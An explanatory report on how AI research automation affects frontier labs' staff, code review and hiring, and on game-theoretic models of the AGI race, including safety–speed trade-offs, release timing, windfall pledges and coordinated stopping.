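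Headcounts don't yet show AI developers replacing their researchers. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, according to figures 宁 cites, while Claude was writing most of the company's merged code. The median Anthropic researcher had been there for only 0.8 years, mostly because of hiring rather than turnover, since after growth of 150% at least 60% of the staff must have joined within the past year. Meta hired 778 research scientists over a year and lost 785.

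Researchers also move between firms often. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026) reports that about 50 researchers and engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic or Meta in a year. Some of the most sought-after people work on automation itself. In July 2026, Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, which she had co-founded, and reportedly joined OpenAI two days later to lead its research on recursive self-improvement (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026).

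### Engineers and the limits of review

Engineers are more exposed than researchers because AI has taken over more of their work. Two large studies of programmers show what happens when code takes much less work to produce, though neither focused on frontier developers.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their output, measured by merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into a shared codebase) per engineer. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

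AI may not account for the whole doubling. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated that AI multiplied output by about 1.5. The true effect could be anywhere between that and a doubling, because AI may also have caused some of the shared changes. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so most firms should expect smaller gains. In code from before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant.

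People could not review code as fast as they wrote it with AI. The company's number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. By the end, AI reviewers covered 84% of pull requests. Counting reversed changes is a crude measure of quality, and it would miss code that works but is hard to maintain.

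Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect on finished software as well as on code. They compared more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases of finished software by only 30%. More new apps appeared in the main app stores, but judging by ratings and downloads, people didn't spend more time on new apps overall.

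In Demirer and colleagues' model, when AI produces the work at some stage, the usable amount is the smaller of what it produces and what people can review. If agents write 40 changes a day and a developer can check 10, doubling the agents' output adds no usable changes. Each later stage also needs human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort at the next. Suppose 1% more code initially raises output at the next stage by 0.5%. By their formula, even unlimited code would then raise that output by only 26% if effort at that stage stayed the same.

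Engineers who can tell whether a change is safe should therefore become more valuable, and those who only turn instructions into code less valuable. But a firm can also decide to check less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and other organisations with AI projects. It found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, but sometimes less than 30% of those from developers running fleets of agents. People had reviewed only about 50% of those developers' work before they had agents, so agents explain only part of the gap.

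Engineers may also face new competition from their managers. At the company that He and colleagues studied, managers produced 86% more pull requests when they adopted AI, compared with 27% to 42% more for engineers. The managers started from a low base, but AI evidently let people who had written little code contribute more.

### Junior staff

Junior engineers have traditionally learned what good work looks like by doing routine tasks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) calls the loss of this way of learning the "Missing Junior Loop". If AI does the routine work, firms have less reason to hire beginners, and later there are fewer experts to check what AI produces. A single firm has little incentive to prevent this, because a rival could hire the people it had paid to train. The paper also describes a possible remedy, in which AI provides simulated practice that lets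 people learn faster than on the job.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps experienced programmers more than inexperienced ones. A study in *Science*, described in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, found that less experienced programmers used AI most but that experienced ones got the productivity gains. Its data end in 2024, and a study by He and colleagues with more recent data found no significant difference in gains between junior and senior engineers. An equal percentage gain doesn't guarantee equal demand for both groups, though, since a firm that needs more review would still prefer people who can do it.

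Pay is rising quickly at the top of the junior market. In China, large technology firms pay doctoral interns in core AI teams 5,000 to 6,000 yuan (about $750 to $900) a day, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Two years earlier the average was about 10,000 yuan a month. These interns are a small elite whom firms hope to keep as researchers, so their pay is a poor guide to an ordinary graduate's prospects. Comparing junior and senior hiring would be a more useful test, but the headcounts for Anthropic and Meta don't separate the two.

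Senior staff face a related problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the "Codifier's Curse". When experts write down how they make decisions, or correct an AI system's mistakes, they create data that could train their replacements. Each expert has a reason to do so, because it makes their work easier or earns them a reward now. Anthropic already uses records of its researchers' sessions to test whether Claude can choose a better next step than a person.

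### Academics without large computing budgets

AI can do the work of an engineering team that an academic's university could never afford. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering cheaply but lacked judgement, which an academic could supply.

Computing power remains the main obstacle. Whitfill and Wu's second analysis focuses on the number of experiments a team can run near the scale of the largest models. A university with a thousandth of the computing power needed for a frontier training run can't run any. If experiments at a thousandth of that scale reliably predict the full-scale results, however, the university can run one useful experiment, while a developer with a thousand times as much computing power can run a thousand. Like startups with few chips, academics should therefore do best on theory or on questions that small models can answer.

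Many have moved to industry instead. 钟 cites a count by *The Atlantic* of more than 80 professors who left American universities for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic in the past few years. They include both economists and computer scientists. Charles Jones, whose 1995 growth model underlies much of the work on self-reinforcing AI progress, joined Anthropic's research institute in June 2026 while on leave from Stanford, according to 新智元. These moves give researchers access to more computing and better models, but leave universities with fewer people to train the next generation or to check developers' claims from outside.

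### Could employees still restrain their firms?

Employees can restrain a firm by leaving or by staying and protesting. IT之家 reports that a safety lead at OpenAI resigned in October 2026 and criticised AI companies for being far too incautious. Staff have also acted together, as in the employees' letter of July 2026. Such actions have more influence if the firm can't easily do without the employees involved. The earlier production model roughly estimates how much departures could harm a firm with 100 researchers and AI labour equivalent to 900 more.

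| Share of tasks AI can do | Research lost if 20 people leave | Research lost if everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 100% |
| Half | 18% | 100% |
| Three quarters | 11% | 100% |
| All | 2% | 10% |

A partial walkout does less damage as automation advances, but a complete one still stops research as long as some tasks need people. In practice, managers could do some of those tasks, and the firm could hire replacements. If a firm cuts its staff, losing each remaining researcher could hurt it more. For example, if AI can do three quarters of the tasks, a firm with 100 researchers loses about 3% of its research when five leave, while a firm with 20 loses about 22%. Twenty people can also agree on a joint demand more easily than a thousand.

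This is the best reason to think that employees' influence could survive a long period of partial automation, but it no longer applies once AI can do everything. Restrepo notes that today's economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working, but that in a fully automated economy "we would not be missed".

Even indispensable employees may not use their influence. Much of their pay is in shares, which could lose value if a protest held the firm back. Dario Amodei has reportedly warned Anthropic's staff that more and more recruits are coming for the money instead of the mission. Researchers may also give up more by leaving as they depend more on their employer's unreleased models and chips. Someone who moves to a rival may slow one firm while speeding up another, so resignations slow the industry only if people leave frontier research altogether or persuade several firms to change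 course.

Employees who are easy to replace can still protest effectively if they have evidence of a serious risk, because they can take it to a regulator or a journalist. But they can only report what they know about. If a few people supervise thousands of agents and read little of their output, fewer employees will be able to notice that something is wrong.

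## Why would developers take risks that none of them wants, and would sharing the gains help?

If employees lose the power to slow their firm down, restraint has to come from the firm's own interests. Leaders who dislike a dangerous race as much as their staff do may still take risks, because a firm that takes longer over safety may lose to one that doesn't, and it would still suffer from any disaster the winner caused. The simplest models of this problem have each firm choose once between speed and safety. They leave out rivals' ability to watch and respond to one another, but they show where the pressure to take risks comes from.

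### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

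Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level just below 0.8. Winning would be worth almost 0.8 to the follower, compared with 0.5 for losing, so the follower would take the risk. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its own safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to go down to 0.2 to win, which is worth no more than losing (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2).

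The leader therefore wins with a 60% chance of disaster, and both teams are worse off than if the leader had won safely. The leader's payoff is 0.4 instead of 1, and the follower's is 0.2 instead of 0.5. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when the maximum capability is 2.

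| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages depend on an arbitrary maximum capability, so only comparisons between them are meaningful. Risk rises with enmity and usually with the number of teams. It falls as the maximum rises, because differences in capability then matter more than the small advantage a team can gain by taking fewer precautions.

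A team that knows a rival is just behind it has a specific reason to take more risk, while a team that knows nothing about capabilities has to weigh the risk against a small average gain. This applies to knowledge of capabilities, so it is not a reason for firms to avoid checking each other's safety precautions.

These patterns have exceptions. When enmity is low and capability matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own. When capability matters a lot and is private, more teams can mean less risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

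### Racing for something with negative value

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, winning always has some value. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Each firm in its model divides limited resources between speed, which improves the firm's chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

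Above a critical number of firms, the expected value of achieving AGI becomes negative for each of them. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why they don't stop. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200. With two equal firms and a 10% risk, each expects a gain of 25 (0.9 × 100 / 2 − 0.1 × 200). With five firms and a 20% risk, each expects a loss of 24. But a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still face the risk of catastrophe. Even if its exit lowered the risk to 17%, it would expect to lose 34, so it stays in. Dziuda says in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

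This would explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions of dollars on it. It also gives them a selfish reason to ask for regulation, since a rule that binds every firm removes the pressure to match rivals' speed.

The critical number of firms also determines whether limiting resources such as chips makes AGI safer. With fewer firms than this, giving each firm more resources reduces the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives, because firms can do more safety work alongside their other research. With more firms, the extra resources increase the risk. A limit on chips could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry but increase it in a concentrated one. In both cases, more resources bring AGI sooner, so a limit would give society more time.

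A firm can also help by committing itself to a slower pace. In this model, its rivals then slow down too instead of taking advantage, and all of them can end up better off. But the rivals have to believe the commitment, and they have little reason to believe a promise that the firm can withdraw whenever it likes.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for someone else to

A developer also has to decide when to release a model whose safety is uncertain. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can release now or later. A firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market. Its release also shows whether the model is safe, and the firm can withdraw the model if it isn't. A firm that waits can run private tests, which may give the wrong answer.

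Choi and colleagues assume that an early release has a negative expected payoff in the first period, because the firm would be liable for some of the harm. If private tests were perfect, two firms acting together would both wait and test. But competing firms may both release early, because each wants the customers who would otherwise go to its rival.

This is more likely if the two models tend to be safe or unsafe together, as they might if developers use similar methods. Being first matters most when the rival's model is also safe, since an unsafe rival would have to leave the market anyway. If each model has a 70% chance of being safe and the risks are independent, both are safe 49% of the time. If the risks are perfectly correlated, both are safe 70% of the time, so being first is more likely to matter.

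When private tests are poor, firms may release too little, because both firms learn from one firm's release but the firm that releases takes the risk. Each may wait for the other, even when they would earn more in total if both released. As models become more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing too early to releasing too little. Eventually the risk gets so high that neither firm would release early, with or without competition.

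Sometimes the firms could either both release early or both wait, depending on what each expects the other to do. Choi and colleagues call the early release a race driven by FOMO, or "fear of missing out". As in a stag hunt, each firm releases early only because it thinks the other will.

Liability can correct part of the problem. A firm with no competitors makes the right choice for society if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. For example, if it keeps a quarter of the benefits as profit, it should pay for a quarter of the harm. With two firms, this isn't enough, because each still gains by taking customers from the other.

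The model assumes that withdrawing an unsafe AI system ends the harm, so it doesn't apply to an irreversible disaster. It also applies less well to systems that developers use only internally. Other firms can't learn from a developer's experience with a system they have never seen, and the developer can use that system to speed up research without releasing it.

### When is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

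In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a condition that separates a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Their players are countries, such as the United States and China, but the same arithmetic works for firms.

Each player chooses a cautious or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets a smaller amount, *B*. If both choose the same path, each has an even chance of being first. A cautious player facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either player accelerates, both face an expected loss *c* from the added danger.

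The table shows one player's expected payoff when *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2.

| | Rival is cautious | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious** | 60 | 36 − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | 84 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 24, whatever the danger. If the rival is cautious, accelerating is better only when *c* is below 24. The race is then a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is above 24, it becomes a stag hunt, so mutual caution is stable too. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if:

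(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a player gains by accelerating against a cautious rival, before counting the danger. All of these quantities are the players' own estimates, so changing their opinions can change the game. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and a co-author argue that supporters of racing underestimate its risks and overestimate its private benefits. If that is right, better-informed players would find restraint easier. But Abraham and colleagues assume that both players make the same estimates, and changing one player's mind might not be enough.

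Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the more pessimistic conclusion that greater danger doesn't slow the race at all. In this model the race is already under way, and a player that waits expects its rival to deploy AGI. Suppose AGI costs 10 to deploy and has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in which each player loses 1,000. Each player then faces the same expected loss of 100 from a disaster whether it comes first or second, so that loss doesn't affect its choice between deploying and waiting.

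Deploying is then better than coming second once a safe AGI is worth about 11 to the winner. But the winner would expect a net gain only if it were worth at least 122, and the two players combined would expect one only if it were worth at least 233. Tan calls the range from 11 to 122 the "suicide region" because players there deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. If a disaster were twice as harmful, players would still deploy at 11, but the winner would expect a gain only if a safe AGI were worth at least 233.

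The two models differ less than they seem to. In the table for Abraham and colleagues' model, the danger also has no effect on a player's choice when the rival accelerates, because the player bears *c* either way. Tan's players always face a rival that accelerates. The models therefore differ on whether a firm's restraint would lead its rival to hold back too. If it wouldn't, making the danger clearer won't help.

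It could even speed up the race. Suppose each developer thinks its own AGI would have a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, then by its own estimate each developer cuts its expected loss from 200 to 100 by being first. That reduction is more than the deployment cost of 10, so each would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Both act on the belief that they are safer, though at most one of them can be right. Tan concludes that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", wouldn't slow such a race unless it led to rules that changed the payoffs.

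### What research automation changes in these models

Two of these models include a link to research automation. Choi and colleagues mention that first-mover advantage can come from an "intelligence feedback loop", in which a developer with better internal models improves the next ones faster. Tan assumes that AGI would improve itself and leave almost nothing for whoever came second. The other effects in the table are inferences from the models and from the evidence on automation.

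| Quantity | How research automation might change it | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize | Larger, because the winner also gets a better research workforce | More reason to race |
| Value of being first | Larger if a lead grows, smaller if rivals learn quickly from the leader | More or less reason to race |
| Cost of caution | Larger, because a delay of a given length holds up more research | More reason to cut safety |
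| Level of risk | Higher if people check less, lower if AI speeds up safety work | Depends on whether rivals would respond to restraint |

The faster AI makes research, the more progress a safety review delays. If research becomes five times as fast, a one-week review delays as much progress as a five-week review did before.

In Abraham and colleagues' model, this would lower *x*, the cautious player's chance of being first. Suppose the expected loss from danger is 30, so that mutual caution is stable in the earlier example. If automation reduces *x* from 0.2 to 0.05, the gain from accelerating rises from 24 to 36, and the race becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Mutual caution would then be stable only if the expected loss exceeded 36. Whether caution stays stable therefore depends on whether the danger or the advantage of speed grows faster.

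Automation could also bring AGI closer, which would make today's earnings less important. In another version of the model, each player sticks with one path and earns money every round until AGI arrives. If the expected cost of danger is only 10 and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual caution is stable when a cautious player earns at least 1.6 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 14 more. A steady income from safe products would therefore do less to restrain firms that expected AGI soon.

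In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, automation could make the leader safer, because if it lets the leader pull away, the leader no longer has to cut safety to stay ahead. Every firm might race harder at first for the chance of a decisive lead, and the eventual leader might then have room to be careful. The danger would be greatest while firms were still close together and expected the gap to grow soon.

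The effect of automation is less clear in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. If automated researchers count as extra resources for every firm, they would make AGI safer in an industry with few firms and more dangerous in one with many. But that prediction assumes that firms can move AI labour freely between speed and safety. Anthropic's agents did well on a safety problem with a clear score, but many safety problems have no such score, so extra AI labour might mostly add speed.

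### What makes cooperation easier

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, names five conditions that make firms more likely to cooperate on safety. One is that firms trust each other. The other four concern the payoffs, and the stag hunt described earlier shows how each works. In that game, a firm gets 4 if both hold back, 1 if only it holds back, 3 if only it races and 2 if both race. It holds back if it thinks the other firm is more than 50% likely to do so. The table shows how this threshold falls when one payoff changes by half a point.

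| Condition | Change in payoff | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| Larger shared gains from cooperation | Both hold back: 4 to 4.5 | 40% |
| Smaller gain from racing against a restrained rival | Race alone: 3 to 2.5 | 40% |
| Smaller loss from holding back alone | Hold back alone: 1 to 1.5 | 33% |
| Larger shared losses if everyone races | Both race: 2 to 1.5 | 33% |

The last condition is harder to meet than it looks, because a disaster caused by one reckless firm would also hurt a firm that had held back. If the risk of disaster takes half a point off every outcome in which anyone races, the trust needed falls only to 40%, and it falls only because racing against a restrained rival becomes less attractive.

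Askell and colleagues suggest that firms should correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research problems, open more of their work to oversight and reward high safety standards. Firms could do this while still competing on products and research. Drug companies gain a lot by being first, yet they don't race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies pay for much more of the harm they cause.

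Rapid progress makes cooperation harder because regulators and courts may respond too slowly. It also gives firms less chance to reward or punish each other later, which makes the race more like a game played only once. Askell and colleagues were more cautious than later modelers about assuming that the winner takes all. They thought AI development might have no finish line, and that followers sometimes do better than pioneers.

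### Would fewer competitors be safer?

Mergers are the most direct way to reduce competition. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In their model, going from five teams to two can cut the risk of disaster from 45% to 23%, but they assume that merged teams are no more capable than separate ones.

Suppose three developers have capabilities of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.2, and enmity is 0.5. The leader is ahead by 0.2, so its safety level is 0.4 (0.2 divided by 0.5). If the top two merge and keep a capability of 2.0, they are 0.8 ahead of the third, which is enough for complete safety. If the second and third merge instead and reach 1.95 by pooling their chips and staff, the lead shrinks to 0.05 and the leader's safety level falls to 0.1. A merger of followers could therefore make the race more dangerous, even though it leaves fewer competitors.

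A merger also doesn't solve the problem of harm to outsiders. In Choi and colleagues' model, two merged firms wouldn't release an AI model early to take customers from each other, but they might still release one early if they were liable for too little of the harm.

The leading developers haven't merged, and new firms keep getting close to the frontier. Competition law could block a merger between leaders, and open-weight models would make it easier for new rivals to replace those that merged. OpenAI also says it aims to spread AI widely, and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, warns against a future in which a few companies control superintelligence. A merger could make that danger worse even if it reduced the risk of an accident.

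Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could also make a race safer, even though it adds a competitor. The project would put safety ahead of speed, and private firms would respond by being more careful. But a government in a hurry to beat another country might not run such a project cautiously.

### What happened to OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Keeping this promise would have had some of the effects of a merger. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

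The promise addresses the danger of a close race. If the follower withdraws, the leader no longer has to cut safety to stay ahead, and the follower's staff and chips can help make the leader's AI safer. The follower also loses little by withdrawing when the leader is far ahead. In Abraham and colleagues' example, a follower with a 5% chance of winning has an expected payoff of 24 if it keeps racing and 20 if it withdraws. It therefore gains from withdrawing if this reduces its expected loss from disaster by more than 4. A follower with a 50% chance of winning would need a reduction of more than 40.

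But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether a rival was safe enough to help. In Tan's model, developers race partly because each thinks it is the safest, and a developer that thinks so would rarely judge a rival safe enough. The trigger could also fail in a close race, because several developers might each have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, leaving it unclear which should help which. The charter also did not specify what the assisted project would owe OpenAI in return.

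OpenAI's principles of April 2026 don't mention the promise. Desmarais (2026) notes in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing* that the new document describes OpenAI as a much larger force in the world than it used to be. The new principles say OpenAI expects it may need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That leaves room for a joint slowdown, but the principles don't specify what would trigger one or commit OpenAI to giving up its own project.

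OpenAI dropped the promise without ever publicly invoking it, which shows that a firm can abandon a voluntary commitment before anyone can test it. The removal isn't evidence that OpenAI would have broken the promise. By 2026 OpenAI also had investors who expected a return, and a company with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue would lose far more by ceasing to compete than a small research laboratory would.

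### Can a promise to share survive a large lead?

Another approach is to let the race continue but make losing less harmful. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a pledge by AI firms to donate a large share of any extremely high profits to good causes. Such profits seem unlikely when a firm signs, so the pledge costs it little at first.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds this pledge to Armstrong and colleagues' model. A firm might slightly prefer keeping its winnings over donating them, but much prefer donating them over letting a rival have them. When every firm has pledged to donate most of its winnings, who wins matters less, so the pledge works like a reduction in enmity.

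In the earlier race, the leader was ahead by 0.2 and had a safety level of 0.4. Suppose firms value a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar they keep. If both firms pledge about 65% of the prize, the leader can be completely safe and still win, and its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.87. It gives up most of the prize but is much more likely to survive to collect the rest.

A leader that is far ahead gets no such benefit, because it can already choose complete safety without losing its lead. The table shows the largest share a leader could pledge without making itself worse off, assuming the same enmity and the same value for donations.

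| Lead | Leader's safety without a pledge | Largest pledge that doesn't cost the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 100% |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 or more | 1 | None |

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* concludes that firms would have no incentive to leave a pledge to share gains in the middle of the race, but its own model doesn't support this for large leads. In the paper's standard settings (two firms, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 2), each firm expects a payoff of about 0.58 without a pledge and 0.8 if both pledge all their gains. Both should therefore sign before they know who will lead. Once they know, the leader would be better off without the pledge if its lead is above 0.4, which happens in about 64% of cases.

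The pledge therefore has to bind the firm after its interests have changed. The paper acknowledges that a firm with a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Automating research would worsen this problem if it let one developer pull far ahead. Rivals might also learn of that lead too late if the developer kept its best models in-house.

Rivals might need a large share to be willing to wait. In Tan's model, the winner shares the prize with the loser instead of donating it. In the earlier example, where each player would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the loser would have to get about 48% of the prize for the players to wait as long as is best for both. The required share approaches half as the danger grows and sharing becomes more necessary. Money is also easier to share than military power or control over later AI systems, and a rival that cares mainly about those may not accept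 money instead.

No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI's public language has moved away from the idea of limiting profit. According to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, the mission statement in the company's 2022 tax filing included the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but the version it filed in late 2025 did not. OpenAI could still share a great deal, but the change makes it harder to hold the company to an early statement of intent.

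Even a signed contract can change before its terms take effect. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft provided that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) reports that this clause appeared to end in April 2026. The clause governed who would own the gains from AGI and was not a pledge to share them with rivals, and the two companies were free to renegotiate it. Firms that signed a windfall clause could also agree to drop it unless it gave outsiders the right to object.

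Firms could make sharing more reliable by handing over assets before a leader emerges. Tan proposes a similar arrangement for liability, in which a developer deposits money with an independent custodian before deployment and forfeits it by deploying an AGI without a safety certificate. In Tan's two-player model, the deposit would have to be twice each player's loss from a disaster to match the total loss, and no firm could afford that if the disaster were global. A smaller deposit would still discourage early deployment, but a firm that expected to dominate the world economy might accept losing it.

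*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary fund, paid for out of the gains from the race, that would also support safety research. This research would make AGI safer before anyone deployed it, so some of the benefit wouldn't depend on the winner keeping a promise. If competition law allowed it, firms could also exchange shares while none of them was far ahead. If one firm later took a large lead, its rivals would already own part of it, although they would still depend on courts and regulators to protect their shares.

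## Can rivals keep to a slower pace without an enforcer?

Firms can reward and punish each other even when they can't count on a court or regulator to enforce a promise. One-shot models leave this out. In practice, a developer that slowed down would watch its rivals and speed up again if they didn't follow, and the rivals would know this.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum in January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". The paper works out when firms could stop without such an agreement.

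### Stopping when everyone can see

In this model, two firms improve their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. The risk at any moment depends only on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk is zero and they keep earning profits.

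A firm deciding whether to continue compares the growth rate of its profits with the hazard rate. If progress raises its profits by 50% a year and the hazard rate is 0.2 a year, it continues. It wants to stop once the hazard rate reaches the growth rate of its profits.

In one of the paper's examples, a firm that is level with its rival can raise its profits at a rate of 80% a year, with 30 points coming from a more valuable product and 50 from a larger market share. The upper threshold is about 3.5 years, when the hazard rate, which starts at 0.2, reaches 0.8. The lower threshold is 1.9 years, when a firm whose rival had never left the starting point would want to stop, because it would already have 87% of the market and little more to gain.

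If the firms see each other's decisions immediately, the leading technology always stops advancing somewhere between these two points. The total chance of disaster is about 44% if it stops at the lower point and 78% if it stops at the upper one, so a race can be very dangerous even if it ends.

The argument for the upper threshold starts with a firm whose rival has already stopped. At the threshold, nothing this firm could still gain is worth the risk, so it stops too. If both firms are still going when they reach the threshold, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop as well. Stopping therefore ends the race for both, while continuing could at best win a lead over a rival that stood still, which isn't worth the risk. The argument also works with more than two firms, since each can count on the others to stop in turn.

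The firms won't stop before the lower threshold because the model assumes that having a more advanced rival never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress. The last firm still advancing therefore has at least as much reason to continue as a firm whose rival has made no progress.

### When the news arrives late

Now suppose that a firm finds out only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. In another of the paper's examples, the hazard rate is 1 a year, which means that disaster comes after an average of one year of racing. Each firm's profits grow at 50% a year from its own progress and shrink at 25% a year from its rival's, and it discounts future profits at 10% a year. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a firm, in multiples of its current yearly profit.

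| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops, but its rival never finds out | 0.74 |

Both firms would gain enormously by stopping together. But if the rival races until it hears of a stop, a firm that stops first might end up with 0.74 instead of 1.18. When the average delay is longer than 15 years, racing forever is an equilibrium, and racing forever makes disaster certain. Stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so the firms could do either.

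The fifteen-year limit is very lenient because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous. With a hazard rate of 0.6, the limit falls to seven years. More dangerous technology makes it easier for the firms to stop, because each has less to lose by stopping first.

Faster detection prevents the firms from racing forever, but it doesn't make them stop on time. Each would prefer to stop second, since it gains ground after its rival stops, so both may continue past the upper threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay.

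### When a rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that the other is rational. The paper then allows for a "crazy type" that never stops, no matter what its rival does. A developer that didn't believe in the danger would behave in much the same way.

Suppose each firm in the last example thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational. The table shows what different strategies are worth for three average detection delays.

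| Strategy | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on an agreed date | 1.51 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Agree to a date, but keep going until the rival's stop is confirmed | 1.42 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Stop first, when even a rational rival waits for the news | 0.86 | 1.07 | 1.31 |
| Race forever against a rival that does the same | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |

With a four-year delay, the firms can keep an agreement to stop on the same day. A firm that waited for proof would have to race for years before getting it, so waiting is worth less (1.42) than stopping (1.51).

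With a one-year delay, waiting is worth 1.65, so each firm breaks the agreement and waits for the other to go first. Neither wants to go first, because that is worth less than racing forever, so every equilibrium ends in disaster.

With a three-month delay, a rational rival would respond so quickly that a firm would gain more by slowing down first than by racing forever. Restraint becomes possible again, but only if one firm slows down first.

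In this example, better detection therefore does harm when it cuts the average delay below about 2.3 years, and it starts to help again only below about seven months. Even with instant detection, two rational firms with such low trust could still race forever with a probability of up to 30%. That limit would be about 0.2% if each thought the other was 50% likely to be rational. Below about 5% trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster, however fast detection is.

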